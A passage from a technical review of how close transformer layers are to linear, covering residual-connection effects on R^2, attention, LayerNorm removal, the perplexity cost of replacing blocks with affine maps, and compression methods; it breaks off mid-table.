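That exception matters when tokens are scarce. *MLLM-Microscope* (Mussabayev and Mussabayev, 2026) applies the score to two models that process images and text, and reports almost perfect linearity for both kinds of token. The text result is uninformative because the sample has only 1,563 tokens with vectors of length 4,096, few enough for a matrix to match exactly. The 21,964 image tokens are a better test.

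### Carrying the input over raises the score

Let $x$ be a token's vector before a layer, $f$ everything the layer adds to it, and $y = x + f$ the result. When Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted $x$ from $y$ and scored $f$ alone, the linearity fell significantly. They show this only as a curve, but they also report that fine-tuning OPT-1.3B on a set of yes-or-no questions raised its score for $f$ by 0.38. Since no score can exceed 1, the score before fine-tuning was at most 0.62.

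A line of algebra connects the two scores. For any matrix $A$ and constant $b$,

$$y - (Ax + b) = f - \big((A - I)x + b\big).$$

An affine approximation of the layer's output is therefore an approximation of $f$ plus the identity matrix, and the best approximations of $y$ and $f$ leave the same fit residual. Only the variance in the denominator differs:

$$1 - R^2_{\text{layer}} = (1 - R^2_f)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}.$$

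Suppose that $f$ is uncorrelated with $x$ and has 1% of its variance. No affine map of $x$ can explain any of the variance in $f$, so $R^2_f$ is 0. The layer's output has 1.01 times the variance of $x$, so the layer scores $1 - 0.01/1.01$, or 0.99. The table gives the layer's score for other cases.

| Share of the output variance that $f$ has | $R^2_f = 0$ | $R^2_f = 0.5$ | $R^2_f = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
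| 1% | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.995 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

A layer can thus score 0.99 by making small, wholly nonlinear changes or larger, mostly linear ones. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the layers' contributions are small compared with the stream, which they say partly explains their result. This explains the high score with $x$ but not the lower score without it, because $R^2$ does not depend on the size of the quantity being approximated.

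Outlier features make the share of $f$ even smaller. In GPT-2, Salfati found that 2 of the 768 principal directions hold 90% of the stream's variance after the fourth layer. If a layer passes those two on unchanged and adds 10% to the variance in the other directions, its contribution is only about 1% of the total variance. The low-variance directions still matter for prediction. When Salfati kept only the eight highest-variance directions between the fourth and ninth layers, which hold about 95% of the variance, GPT-2's perplexity rose from 47 to 3,441.

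Razzhigaev and colleagues report that layers become less linear during pretraining, as measured by the score with $x$, and more linear during fine-tuning, as measured by the score without it. But by the same algebra, the score with $x$ can fall simply because the contributions grow relative to the stream, even if none of them becomes more nonlinear.

It also affects the second score in *MLLM-Microscope*, which is meant to measure the contributions alone. As printed, the formula subtracts the normalized input from the normalized output without rescaling the difference. The fitted matrix can compensate for this subtraction, so the formula gives the same value as the ordinary score. If the software uses this formula, the reported linearity of the contributions adds no evidence beyond the ordinary score.

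A better control is to compare the fitted matrix with plain copying. Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) did this in *Jump to Conclusions* for every pair of layers in a 48-layer GPT-2 and a 24-layer BERT. They fitted each matrix on one random token from each of 9,000 sentences and tested it on 3,000 others. They weighted all coordinates equally when averaging $R^2$, so that a few outlier features could not dominate the result. The fitted matrix beat copying throughout both models, so the layers' contributions have some linear structure of their own. In BERT, copying failed completely between most layers. BERT normalizes the stream after every addition, so some of this failure may come from rescaled coordinates rather than large changes in content.

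The average error can also be low even when the matrix does badly on a few tokens. In some layers of OPT-1.3B, the distribution of errors has a long tail, and Razzhigaev and colleagues suspect that rare features on a few tokens trigger strongly nonlinear processing. A follow-up paper, *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025), compared the matrix's error on each token with how much of the preceding text another network could reconstruct from that token's vectors. Tokens that retained more context, such as articles and punctuation marks, tended to have smaller errors. The correlation ranged from 0.05 in Llama 3 8B to 0.56 in Gemma 2 9B. But the error is an absolute distance, so it may be small only because the layers changed the token very little.

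### Layer contributions in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

Salfati's preprint reports the most specific figures for whole layers. The fit's target is a layer's output minus its input, so the input that the residual connection carries over cannot inflate the scores. For GPT-2, the $R^2$ is about 0.95 at all depths. For Mistral 7B, it rises from 0.17 in the first layer to 0.45 in the sixth, 0.58 in the sixteenth, 0.64 in the twenty-sixth and 0.93 in the last.

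The GPT-2 result is hard to reconcile with Whipp's much lower scores for the model's middle feed-forward blocks, and Salfati's method gives reasons to treat it with caution. Before fitting, Salfati restricts the approximation to the directions that hold 95% of the contribution's sum of squares, but counts everything outside them in the error. The score can therefore hardly exceed 0.95, and GPT-2's score is at that limit. A few dominant directions may be enough to reach it.

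Salfati also does not subtract the average output. If a constant vector accounted for 90% of the sum of squares and the matrix explained half of the rest, the score would again be 0.95. The preprint's table lists GPT-2 scores for layers 15, 25 and 31, although the model has only 12. The figure seems to be a summary rather than separate measurements.

The Mistral scores are more informative because they differ between layers, but their levels are uncertain. Salfati fitted the maps on 8,192 tokens with vectors of length 4,096. Without a ridge penalty, such a fit would score about 0.5 on its own tokens even if the output had no linear relation to the input. The first and sixth layers score below that, so either the ridge penalty was strong or Salfati scored the fits on other tokens. A strong penalty could produce part of the trend, because the residual stream usually grows with depth and a penalty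 of fixed size shrinks the coefficients more where the inputs are small.

Salfati interprets the rise to mean that early layers construct features nonlinearly and late layers refine them almost linearly. That is possible, but a whole layer may also score low because it uses information from other tokens, even if it is linear.

### What a map of single tokens can capture of attention

An attention head, one of several units that work in parallel in an attention block, computes for token $i$

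$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the normalized vector of token $j$, $W$ is a fixed matrix, and the weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1. If the weights were constant, the head would be exactly linear in the whole sequence of vectors. Its nonlinearity comes from the weights, which depend on how well the tokens match.

All the affine maps discussed so far approximate $o_i$ from $x_i$ alone. Such a map can capture the average output, the head's use of the token's own vector at a typical weight, and whatever can be linearly predicted about the other tokens from $x_i$. It misses everything else, even if the head is simple.

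For example, a head that copies the previous token's vector is exactly linear. But if each coordinate has a correlation of 0.3 with the same coordinate of the previous token, and none with the others, the best per-token map has an $R^2$ of only 0.09. For a head that takes a plain average of ten uncorrelated tokens, including the current one, the $R^2$ is 0.1.

This could also explain the trend in Mistral. In the first layer, a token's vector represents only that token, so a per-token map has almost no access to what attention brings in. In later layers, the vector already contains much of the context, so the map can predict more of what attention adds. The score could therefore rise with depth even if every layer were equally nonlinear. One could separate the two effects by scoring each layer's feed-forward and attention blocks individually, or by giving the affine map the vectors of several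 previous tokens.

Yom Din and colleagues fitted a matrix to each attention block, feed-forward block and normalization step in the 24-layer GPT-2. They then replaced all the parts of one kind with their matrices, from a chosen layer to the end of the model, and checked how often the most likely next token stayed the same. It stayed the same most often when they replaced attention. This is remarkable because the matrices act on each token separately, so no information can pass between tokens from the chosen layer onward. They speculate that the model has often gathered the context it needs in its early layers.

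The experiment ranks the parts by how much harm replacing them does, not by how linear they are. The setup may also favour attention. The researchers point out that replacing feed-forward blocks or normalization with linear maps may gradually disrupt the remaining attention blocks, whereas replacing attention leaves no such blocks to disrupt.

Results for a larger model suggest that many attention blocks are dispensable. Erdogan and colleagues replaced 8 of Mistral 7B's 32 attention blocks with affine maps, which lowered the model's average score on eight benchmarks from 70.2 to 70.0. Deleting 8 attention blocks with an existing pruning method lowered it to 69.4, only 0.6 points below the score with affine maps, although the gap was larger when more blocks were replaced or deleted.

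Some heads may be easy to approximate because their output is almost the same for every token. In an original GPT-2 model, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* found that 55% of the heads gave the first token at least 30% of their attention. If the first token's vector is similar in every sequence, much of what these heads add is close to a constant, which an affine map can reproduce.

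### Normalization and a fixed scale

Normalization is the natural case for a scalar approximation. GPT-2's version, LayerNorm, computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's own coordinates, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are fixed vectors that the model learned. Subtracting the mean is linear, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ only rescale and shift. All the nonlinearity comes from dividing by $\sigma$, which differs from token to token. If every token had the same $\sigma$, the whole step would be affine.

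How good a fixed scale is depends on how much the lengths of the vectors vary. Suppose that the direction of a vector is independent of its length $\ell$ and that the directions average out to zero. The best scalar then explains

$$R^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell]^2}{\mathbb{E}[\ell^2]} = \frac{1}{1 + c^2}$$

of the variance, where $c$ is the standard deviation of the length divided by its mean. If the lengths vary by 10%, the scalar explains 99%. But if one token in 128 is ten times as long as the others, like the first token of a sequence in GPT-2, the score drops to 0.65. The least-squares scalar tries to accommodate the long vectors and makes all the ordinary ones 40% too short. A full affine map can do better, because the first token's vector also has an unusual direction, which a matrix can shrink separately.

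*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* replaces $\sigma$ with its average over many tokens. In the example above, this would leave ordinary tokens 7% too short and the first token more than nine times too long. Making the replacement everywhere at once irreparably breaks the model, so the researchers made the replacements one at a time and fine-tuned GPT-2 on web text in between. They started with the normalizations before the feed-forward blocks, then did those before the attention blocks, and finally the one before the output. An additional loss term penalized differences in $\sigma$ between tokens.

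The table shows how much higher each resulting model's loss is than that of the better control, which is either the original model or one given the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning. The filtered Pile leaves out sequences with tokens that never occur in the web text.

| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Added loss, web text | Added loss, filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | 0.067 | 0.086 |
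| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | 0.025 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

For GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the added loss of about 0.03 corresponds to 2.6% higher perplexity. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gaps.

On the unfiltered Pile, however, the modified GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. The median loss rose only from 1.01 to 1.09, so very few sequences must have caused nearly all of the increase in the average. The paper attributes this to extreme overconfidence on those sequences. When an unusual input produces a very long vector, true normalization shrinks it, but a fixed scale does not.

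The experiment shows that the models can learn to do without the nonlinearity in normalization, but not that normalization was close to linear in the original models. Fine-tuning changed the models so that a fixed scale would suit them. In the modified GPT-2 Medium, for example, the first token's vector stays at a length of about 300 to 500 instead of becoming far longer than the other tokens' vectors.

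There is good evidence that the original models do use it. A few hidden units in GPT-2's last feed-forward block, called confidence neurons, add a large vector to the stream that raises or lowers the scores of all possible next tokens about equally. This hardly changes their order but makes the stream longer. The final normalization then divides by a larger $\sigma$, which moves the scores closer together and makes the prediction less certain. This cannot work with a fixed scale, and replacing these units' activations with their averages no longer had any effect on the loss. The modified GPT-2 Medium was also more overconfident. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.034, compared with probably 0.019 in the original (the paper prints 0.0019, which lies outside its confidence interval).

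Interpretability researchers often estimate how much an attention head directly affects the next-token scores by holding the final $\sigma$ at its current value, even though removing the head's output would change it. In the original GPT-2 Small, estimates made with this shortcut were off by 49% of the average true effect. In the version without LayerNorm, the error was necessarily zero because the scale is constant.

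Normalization may matter more during training than afterwards. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that an 8-layer Llama-style model failed to train without normalization, whereas removing the activation function left its perplexity near the baseline. The model without the activation function was still far from linear, because its gated blocks multiplied two projections together.

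### Exact linear maps for a single input

One can also hold $\sigma$ at the value it has for the token at hand. The normalization step then becomes a multiplication by a constant that gives exactly the right output for that token. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* extends this to the whole network. Besides the normalization scales and the factors inside the activation functions, the method freezes the attention weights $a_{ij}$ at the values they take for a given text. What remains is linear, and the model's final vector becomes

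$$y = \sum_i J_i\, x_i,$$

with one matrix $J_i$ for each input token. These matrices reproduce the output with a relative error below $10^{-13}$ in models of up to 14 billion parameters. Unlike a per-token map, they include everything that attention transfers between tokens.

As with a single GELU unit, the exactness is not evidence that the models are nearly linear. The frozen matrices hold only for the text that produced them and, according to the paper, fail even for inputs close to it. For example, doubling a vector leaves its normalized version unchanged but doubles the output of the frozen normalization. Each new text requires new matrices, which take about ten seconds to compute for eight tokens in a model with 3 billion parameters.

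## What happens to predictions when a block is replaced?

Researchers measure the effect of replacing a block by swapping in an approximation, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and recording the rise in loss or perplexity on text not used to fit the approximation. A 10% rise in perplexity adds about 0.095 to the loss whatever the baseline, so percentages allow fairer comparisons between models than points of perplexity do.

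One can also compare the two models' predictions directly. If $P$ is the original model's distribution over the next token and $Q$ is the altered model's, the KL divergence is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the original and altered models make identical predictions, and positive otherwise. The change in loss can be negative, because the altered model may happen to give more probability to the tokens that actually follow. If the original model's predictions $P$ match the true probabilities for the text, the average rise in loss equals the average KL divergence. Otherwise the two can differ, and a replacement can lower the loss without approximating the block well.

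### Why a small error can cost more than a large one

Replacing a block changes its output from $y = g(x)$ to $y - \rho$, where $\rho$ is the fit residual. If the change is small, the loss becomes

$$L(y - \rho) \approx L(y) - \nabla L^\top \rho + \tfrac12\,\rho^\top H \rho,$$

where $\nabla L$ and $H$ hold the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the block's output. If the model's probabilities are right for the text, the term with $\nabla L$ averages zero, because no small change to the output could improve the predictions. Suppose also that $H$ is about the same for every token, and measure the output along the eigenvectors of $H$, with curvatures $h_i$. Then

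$$\text{average cost} \approx \tfrac12\sum_i h_i\,\mathbb{E}[\rho_i^2], \qquad 1 - R^2 = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{E}[\rho_i^2]}{\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(g_i)}.$$

The loss weights the error in each direction by the loss's curvature in that direction, while $R^2$ weights all directions equally. Suppose a block's output has a variance of 99 in a direction with curvature 0.001, and a variance of 1 in a direction with curvature 1. An approximation that misses a tenth of the variance in the high-variance direction has an $R^2$ of 0.90 and adds 0.005 to the loss. An approximation that is exact in the high-variance direction but misses all the variance in the low-variance direction has an $R^2$ of 0.99 and adds 0.5 to the loss, which raises perplexity by 65%.

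Salfati tested whether GPT-2's predictions are more sensitive to some directions of the residual stream than to others by adding a little noise along each principal direction and measuring the change in the next token's log-probability. Averaged over tokens, the sensitivity was about the same in all 768 directions. If this were true of every model, the effect of replacing a block on predictions would depend only on the total size of the error. $R^2$ could still mislead, because it divides that size by the variance of the block's output, so a block with very large outputs can have a high $R^2$ despite a large error.

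### Replacement costs in six models

Balogh fitted affine maps to feed-forward blocks in two GPT-2 and four Pythia models, then replaced one block at a time with its map. The table shows the blocks whose replacement raised perplexity the least and the most, numbered from zero, and the size of each rise.

| Model | Blocks tested | Cheapest | Most expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | block 8, +1.6% | block 23, +12.3% |
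| GPT-2 Large | all 36 | block 5, +0.38% | block 31, +3.7% |
| Pythia-160m | 5 of 12 | block 5, +8.6% | block 2, +117.9% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 of 24 | block 12, +3.1% | block 6, +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | block 6, +7.4% | block 2, +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | all 32 | block 10, +1.9% | block 0, +513% |

Balogh writes that every model has middle layers whose replacement worsens predictions by less than 4%, but no block he tested in Pythia-160m or Pythia-1B meets that threshold. He left out some blocks in three of the Pythia models, and replacing those may have a smaller or larger effect than replacing the ones he tested.

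Replacing block 0 of Pythia-2.8B with an affine map multiplies perplexity by about six. The same replacement in Pythia-1B raises perplexity by 27.1%, and Balogh interprets the difference as a sharp threshold that Pythia crosses as it grows. However, the way he fitted the map could explain at least part of the difference. The input to Pythia's block 0 depends only on the current token, and the 10,000 tokens of running text he used for fitting probably include only two or three thousand distinct ones. An affine map with 2,560 inputs can match about that many distinct tokens exactly and still be very wrong about tokens it has not seen. In GPT-2 Large, where the input to block 0 also depends on position and on other tokens, the replacement raises perplexity by only 1.77%. Fitting the map again on several hundred thousand tokens would show whether the threshold is real.

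The perplexity increase from replacing the same block can also differ between studies. For block 0 of Pythia-160m, Balogh reports an increase of 16.9%, while Whipp reports one of 52 points, which would equal 16.9% only if the baseline were above 300. Their results for block 2 are much closer. Balogh reports 117.9% and Whipp reports 56 points, which is a similar percentage if Whipp's baseline is near Balogh's 45. Both used Wikipedia text and least squares, so small choices in the fit or the evaluation can evidently change the result a lot for some blocks.

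### A high $R^2$ can come with a high cost

Whipp's survey allows a direct comparison between how well an affine map fits a block and how much it harms the predictions.

| Block | Linear $R^2$ | Rise in perplexity (points) |
|---|---|---|
| llama-160m, block 3 | 0.98 | 40 |
| llama-160m, block 0 | 0.96 | 76 |
| GPT-2, block 1 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| Pythia-160m, block 0 | 0.92 | 52 |
| Pythia-160m, block 10 | 0.86 | 12 |
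| GPT-2, block 0 | 0.79 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2, block 10 | 0.67 | 5.5 |
| llama-160m, block 10 | 0.56 | 8.8 |
| llama-160m, block 1 | 0.47 | 19 |
| Pythia-160m, block 1 | 0.45 | 63 |

A low-order function fits block 0 of llama-160m much better than block 0 of GPT-2, but replacing the llama-160m block adds about 1.05 to the loss, compared with 0.04 for the GPT-2 block. Whipp suggests that the residual stream is sensitive to small errors in early layers. This can't be a general rule, because replacing GPT-2's early blocks adds little to the loss, so Whipp treats the sensitivity as specific to each model.

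There is good evidence that the direction of the error matters in block 0 of llama-160m. When Whipp added a rank-16 bilinear term to the affine map, $R^2$ rose by only 0.002, so the squared error shrank by about 5%. But replacing the block now raised perplexity by 43 points instead of 76, which cuts the added loss by about a third. If the loss were equally sensitive to errors in all directions, the added loss should also have fallen by about 5%. The bilinear term must have corrected a small part of the error to which later layers are very sensitive. An added loss of 1 is too large for the second-order expansion to be accurate, but that alone can't explain such a large mismatch. On *Moby-Dick*, the same term reduced the increase in perplexity from 72 to 40 points.

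The term also helped with other blocks whose replacement did a lot of harm to predictions. It reduced the harm from 40 to 12 points for block 3 of llama-160m, from 63 to 33 for block 1 of Pythia-160m, and from 56 to 27 for block 2 of Pythia-160m. From block 4 onwards it made almost no difference. Block 3 of llama-160m is one of the blocks with a single dominant direction, which may produce the huge vector of a sequence's first token. Sun and colleagues found that such blocks in Llama 2 7B are nearly quadratic, so products of inputs may help match that vector's size. Nobody seems to have tested this in llama-160m.

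### Cheap to replace, or cheap to remove?

As noted earlier, a low replacement cost is evidence of linearity only if mean ablation of the same block is costly. Let $L_0$ be the original loss, $L_{\text{affine}}$ the loss with the affine map, and $L_{\text{mean}}$ the loss with the average output. The affine map then recovers the share

$$\frac{L_{\text{mean}} - L_{\text{affine}}}{L_{\text{mean}} - L_0}$$

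of what the model loses under mean ablation. Suppose that affine replacement raises perplexity by 2% in two blocks. If mean ablation raises it by 2.2% in one of them, the affine map recovers only 9% of that block's contribution. If mean ablation raises it by 60% in the other, the map recovers 96%.

Balogh reports neither mean ablation nor removal for any of the six models. His results therefore show that the nonlinearity in many blocks can be removed with little effect on predictions, but not that the blocks are nearly linear. He writes that the linear approximation captures more than 96% of a middle block's effect. That figure seems to come from perplexity increases below 4%, which measure the change in the whole model's predictions, not how much of the block's contribution the approximation preserves. Elsewhere he suggests that middle layers may look linear because their feed-forward blocks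 add little compared with the residual stream. If so, removing those blocks entirely might also increase perplexity only slightly.

Experiments on GPT-2 Small give some indirect evidence. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) removed the model's last feed-forward block, which raised perplexity by 10.1% to 43.3%, depending on which hidden units were active for a token. The middle blocks seem to matter less. Salfati nearly destroyed individual feed-forward blocks by rounding their weights to 2 bits. This caused a KL divergence of only 0.09 to 0.29 in blocks 5 to 9, compared with 0.3 to 2.1 in blocks 2 to 4. Blocks 5 to 9 also have the lowest linear $R^2$ in Whipp's survey, so at least some blocks in GPT-2 are strongly nonlinear but affect predictions only modestly. A replacement test without a baseline would make these blocks look linear. Rounding is not a substitute for mean ablation,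 though, because it also adds errors of its own.

For the last layer of Mistral 7B, Salfati reports removal and mean ablation of the feed-forward block and linear replacement of the whole layer, including attention. Against a baseline of 11.32, the results are:

| Change to the last layer | Rise in perplexity (points) | Added loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map in place of the whole layer | 1.71 | 0.14 |
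| Feed-forward block removed | 3.05 | 0.24 |
| Feed-forward block replaced by its mean output | 4.51 | 0.34 |

The linear map does less harm even though it replaces more of the model, so it must reproduce something useful that varies from token to token. This is better evidence of linear computation than showing only that a replacement does little harm. Surprisingly, the mean output does worse than no output, even though it is the constant with the smallest squared error. A few tokens with enormous outputs can pull the mean far from the typical output, and adding it to every token then does harm. A careful test should therefore report both baselines and use the better one.

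*Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT*, by contrast, found that replacing feed-forward blocks with linear maps gave about the same accuracy as removing them. The researchers started from BERT's last layer and worked backwards, replacing or removing more and more blocks, and fine-tuned each resulting model on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They concluded that only the nonlinear part of these blocks contributes to performance.

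That conclusion is probably too strong. During fine-tuning, the rest of BERT can take over whatever the linear maps did, so the maps may have been useful before retraining even though the result shows they were dispensable after it. The researchers also trained the maps to match only the direction of each block's output. An output with the right direction but the wrong length can disturb the residual stream, which would make linear replacement look worse than it should. Finally, they measured accuracy on 983 examples. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so they could have missed a small advantage for the linear maps.

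### Can linearizing a block improve the model?

Balogh argues that some feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 Medium are "actively harmful", and that the model improves when a linear map replaces them. The first piece of evidence comes from adding a gate, a small classifier that decides for each token whether to use the original block or its affine approximation. In 4 of the 23 blocks, the gated version had slightly lower perplexity than the original, without fine-tuning the model.

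The largest of these improvements in GPT-2 Medium is 0.10%, which is probably too small to distinguish from chance. Balogh evaluated the gates on 12,000 tokens and gives no error bars. In block 12, the affine map adds more than 0.45 to the loss on 5% of tokens and almost nothing on the median token, which suggests a standard deviation of very roughly 0.25 per token. Even if only a third of the tokens go through the map, the standard error of the average is more than 0.1%. He also tried four gates per block and reported the best one, so a few small improvements are likely even if none are real.

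The rest of the argument relies on fine-tuning after replacement, also called healing. Balogh replaced the middle blocks of GPT-2 Medium one at a time and fine-tuned the rest of the model for 50 steps after each replacement. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Blocks replaced | Perplexity | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.17 | |
| 1 | 24.79 | −8.8% |
| 2 | 24.65 | −9.3% |
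| 3 | 25.13 | −7.5% |
| 4 | 25.97 | −4.4% |
| 5 | 27.17 | 0.0% |
| 6 | 28.47 | +4.8% |
| 7 | 30.81 | +13.4% |
| 8 | 32.78 | +20.6% |
| 12 | 46.71 | +71.9% |

The original model in the first row was not fine-tuned, so the drop in the second row could come entirely from 50 steps of fine-tuning on Wikipedia text. Likewise, the result for five blocks shows only that the harm from the replacements equals the benefit from 250 steps of fine-tuning.

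In a longer experiment, Balogh replaced blocks 10 to 13 of GPT-2 Medium with linear maps, which raised perplexity from 22.98 to 27.09. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on a large collection of Wikipedia articles, perplexity fell to 20.64, which is 10.2% below the original, and further training brought it to 13.5% below. This experiment also included the missing control, GPT-2 Medium with all its blocks intact, which reached 14.8% below after plain fine-tuning with the same amount of compute. Fine-tuning therefore explains the whole improvement, and the linear maps made the result slightly worse.

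Only a gated version beat the control. Its perplexity was 17.3% below the original model's and 3% below the control's, in a single run on a single model. It mixes the output of each of the four blocks with that of its affine map, using gates that Balogh trained for another 3,000 steps. It still contains the nonlinear blocks and has 262,000 gate parameters that the control lacks. A gate that only scaled each block's output up or down for different tokens might have achieved the same, so the result does not show that nonlinearity was harmful.

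The linearized model also got worse on LAMBADA, a test made of passages from novels, where its final perplexity was 38.6% above the original model's. Balogh attributes this to the model's specialization in Wikipedia text and not to linearization. However, right after the replacement and before any fine-tuning, perplexity was already 36.7% higher on LAMBADA and 17.9% higher on Wikipedia. Linearization must therefore have caused the initial increase, which was about twice as large on fiction as on the kind of text used to fit the maps. After 200 steps of fine-tuning, the LAMBADA increase had shrunk to 23.7%, but it then grew again. The paper gives no LAMBADA result for the control, so it is unclear how much specialization contributed later.

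Whipp ran a similar control on single blocks. After each replacement, Whipp fine-tuned only the new map for 200 steps on Wikipedia text, and in a separate run gave the original block the same training. The table gives the change in perplexity from the unmodified model, in points.

| Block | Affine map, no healing | Affine map, healed | Original block, healed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, block 1 | +0.77 | −6.92 | −20.70 |
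| GPT-2, block 10 | +4.70 | +2.02 | −20.39 |
| llama-160m, block 1 | +16.21 | −5.64 | −16.01 |

Two of the healed maps beat the unmodified model, but the healed original does far better in all three cases. Whipp concludes that the apparent improvements come from adaptation to Wikipedia. The Wikipedia text used here also has unusual spacing around punctuation, which a model can learn quickly.

The healed figures are not a reliable measure of linearity either. In block 1 of GPT-2, the affine map is 0.77 points worse than the original block without healing and almost 14 points worse when both are healed. The original block has eight times as many parameters and learned more from the same training, so the gap after healing mostly reflects capacity rather than how closely the map approximates the original block.

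### Errors add up when several blocks change

The second-order expansion also helps to explain what happens when several blocks change at once. If two replacements leave errors $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ in the residual stream, and later layers pass them on unchanged, their joint cost is roughly

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[\rho_1^\top H\rho_1] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[\rho_2^\top H\rho_2] + \mathbb{E}[\rho_1^\top H\rho_2].$$

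If the errors are unrelated, their harms to predictions add. If both errors shift the residual stream in the same direction, the last term makes the joint harm larger, and $n$ identical errors do $n^2$ times as much harm as one. Each error also changes the inputs to later blocks, so approximations fitted to the original inputs become less accurate.

In GPT-2 Medium, replacing several blocks together raises perplexity by clearly more than the individual increases combined. Balogh reports that replacing any single block from 2 to 15 raises perplexity by between 1.6% and 2.5%. If these increases only compounded, replacing four blocks would raise perplexity by at most 10% and replacing twelve by at most 34%. Before any fine-tuning, replacing four blocks raised it by 17.9% and replacing twelve raised it by 246%. The single and joint tests used different stretches of text, but this is unlikely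 to explain a gap as large as the one for twelve blocks. Under the expansion, an average correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 between the errors would be enough to explain it, even if the blocks' inputs did not change.

Salfati found a much steeper rise in Mistral 7B, where replacing one whole layer raised perplexity by 1.71 points and replacing five raised it by 151. The corresponding increases in loss were 0.14 and about 2.7. Salfati concludes that linear replacement should stop at a single layer.

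That conclusion may be too pessimistic, because Salfati fitted maps with 4,096 inputs on only 8,192 tokens. According to the sample-size formula for Gaussian inputs, an ordinary least-squares fit with this much data has about twice the error of the best affine map on new text. A ridge penalty like Salfati's reduces the extra error but doesn't remove it. Erdogan and colleagues replaced more layers of Mistral 7B and found a more gradual decline. The table compares their affine maps with outright deletion, using the average score on eight benchmarks. The intact model scores 70.2.

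| Parts replaced or deleted | Affine maps | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 attention blocks | 70.1 | 70.0 |
| 12 attention blocks | 68.3 | 66.5 |
| 16 attention blocks | 58.8 | 52.9 |
| 4 whole layers | 66.1 | 65.5 |
| 8 whole layers | 59.4 | 56.2 |
| 12 whole layers | 49.4 | 37.3 |

When four whole layers are replaced, the affine maps avoid only about an eighth of the harm caused by deletion. They avoid more than a third when twelve are replaced, but most of the harm remains. Part of this advantage may come from the choice of layers, since Erdogan and colleagues picked the layers that looked easiest to approximate linearly, while the deletion method used a different criterion. Benchmark scores and perplexity are also not directly comparable, because a model can become much less certain about the next word and still pick the right answer from a short list.

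Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *ReplaceMe*, compared deletion with a linear map in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They cut out a run of consecutive layers that made up a quarter of the model and tried to compensate with a single matrix $T$. Let $M$ be the output of the last feed-forward block before the cut, $Y$ the residual stream just before that block adds its output, and $L$ the stream after the removed layers. The method looks for the matrix that makes

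$$MT + Y \approx L$$

as accurate as possible. Because $T$ acts on the output of a feed-forward block, one can multiply it into that block's last weight matrix, and the shortened model needs no extra parameters.

Without any healing, the results were as follows:

| Model | LAMBADA perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.11 | 0.70 |
| Layers deleted | 2,217 | 0.58 |
| Matrix fitted by least squares | 20.2 | 0.63 |
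| Matrix fitted by cosine distance | 15.9 | 0.63 |

On LAMBADA, the matrix recovers between 70% and 75% of the increase in loss caused by deletion, but well under half of the drop in accuracy. Much of the damage from deleting these layers is therefore linear and easy to repair, but perplexity is still more than five times the original. The approximation is more limited than a general affine map from the stream before the deleted layers to the stream after them, because $T$ can only modify what one feed-forward block contributes.

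The matrix with the smallest squared error did not give the best predictions, which is expected if the loss is more sensitive to some errors than to others. The choice of text also mattered. When Shopkhoev and colleagues fitted the least-squares matrix to ordinary web pages instead of instructions and answers, average accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.56, slightly below the 0.58 for plain deletion. The model they shortened was trained to follow instructions, so the web pages were probably a poor sample of the inputs it relies on in the benchmarks. They also report that larger cuts require healing.

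### Linear replacement as compression

For compression, speed matters as well as accuracy. Replacing a block with an affine map speeds up a model almost as much as deleting the block, because a single matrix multiplication takes little computation. Erdogan and colleagues measured text generation in Mistral 7B at 1.27 times the original speed with 12 attention blocks replaced, and 1.29 times with 12 deleted. In a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, replacing 12 attention blocks by the same method increased speed by 32% and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Balogh estimates that gates on 23 feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Medium could save about 21% of the computation per token, but he did not measure speed.

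Feed-forward blocks hold most of the parameters, so replacing them could save more. In *Accelerating Large Language Models through Partially Linear Feed-Forward Network*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) first tried the simplest approach, replacing GELU with a fitted straight line throughout Falcon-7B, an open-weight model. This let them merge each block's two matrices into one, but accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 75% to zero. The best affine maps might have done better, because fitting each block's output directly is less restrictive than fitting lines inside the blocks. Still, the result shows that replacing all the blocks can do severe damage even when replacing any single one does little.

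They linearize each hidden unit only where its inputs usually fall. In the models they examined, about 65% of a unit's inputs lie within a fifth of their total range. The system fits a line over each unit's usual range and merges all the lines into one matrix. For each token, it uses a compressed copy of $W_1$ to predict which units have inputs outside their usual ranges. For those units, it subtracts the line's contribution and adds the true output of the activation function.

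The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text after Hu and colleagues compressed the feed-forward blocks by 70% or 80%.

| Model | Original | 70% compression | 80% compression |
|---|---|---|---|
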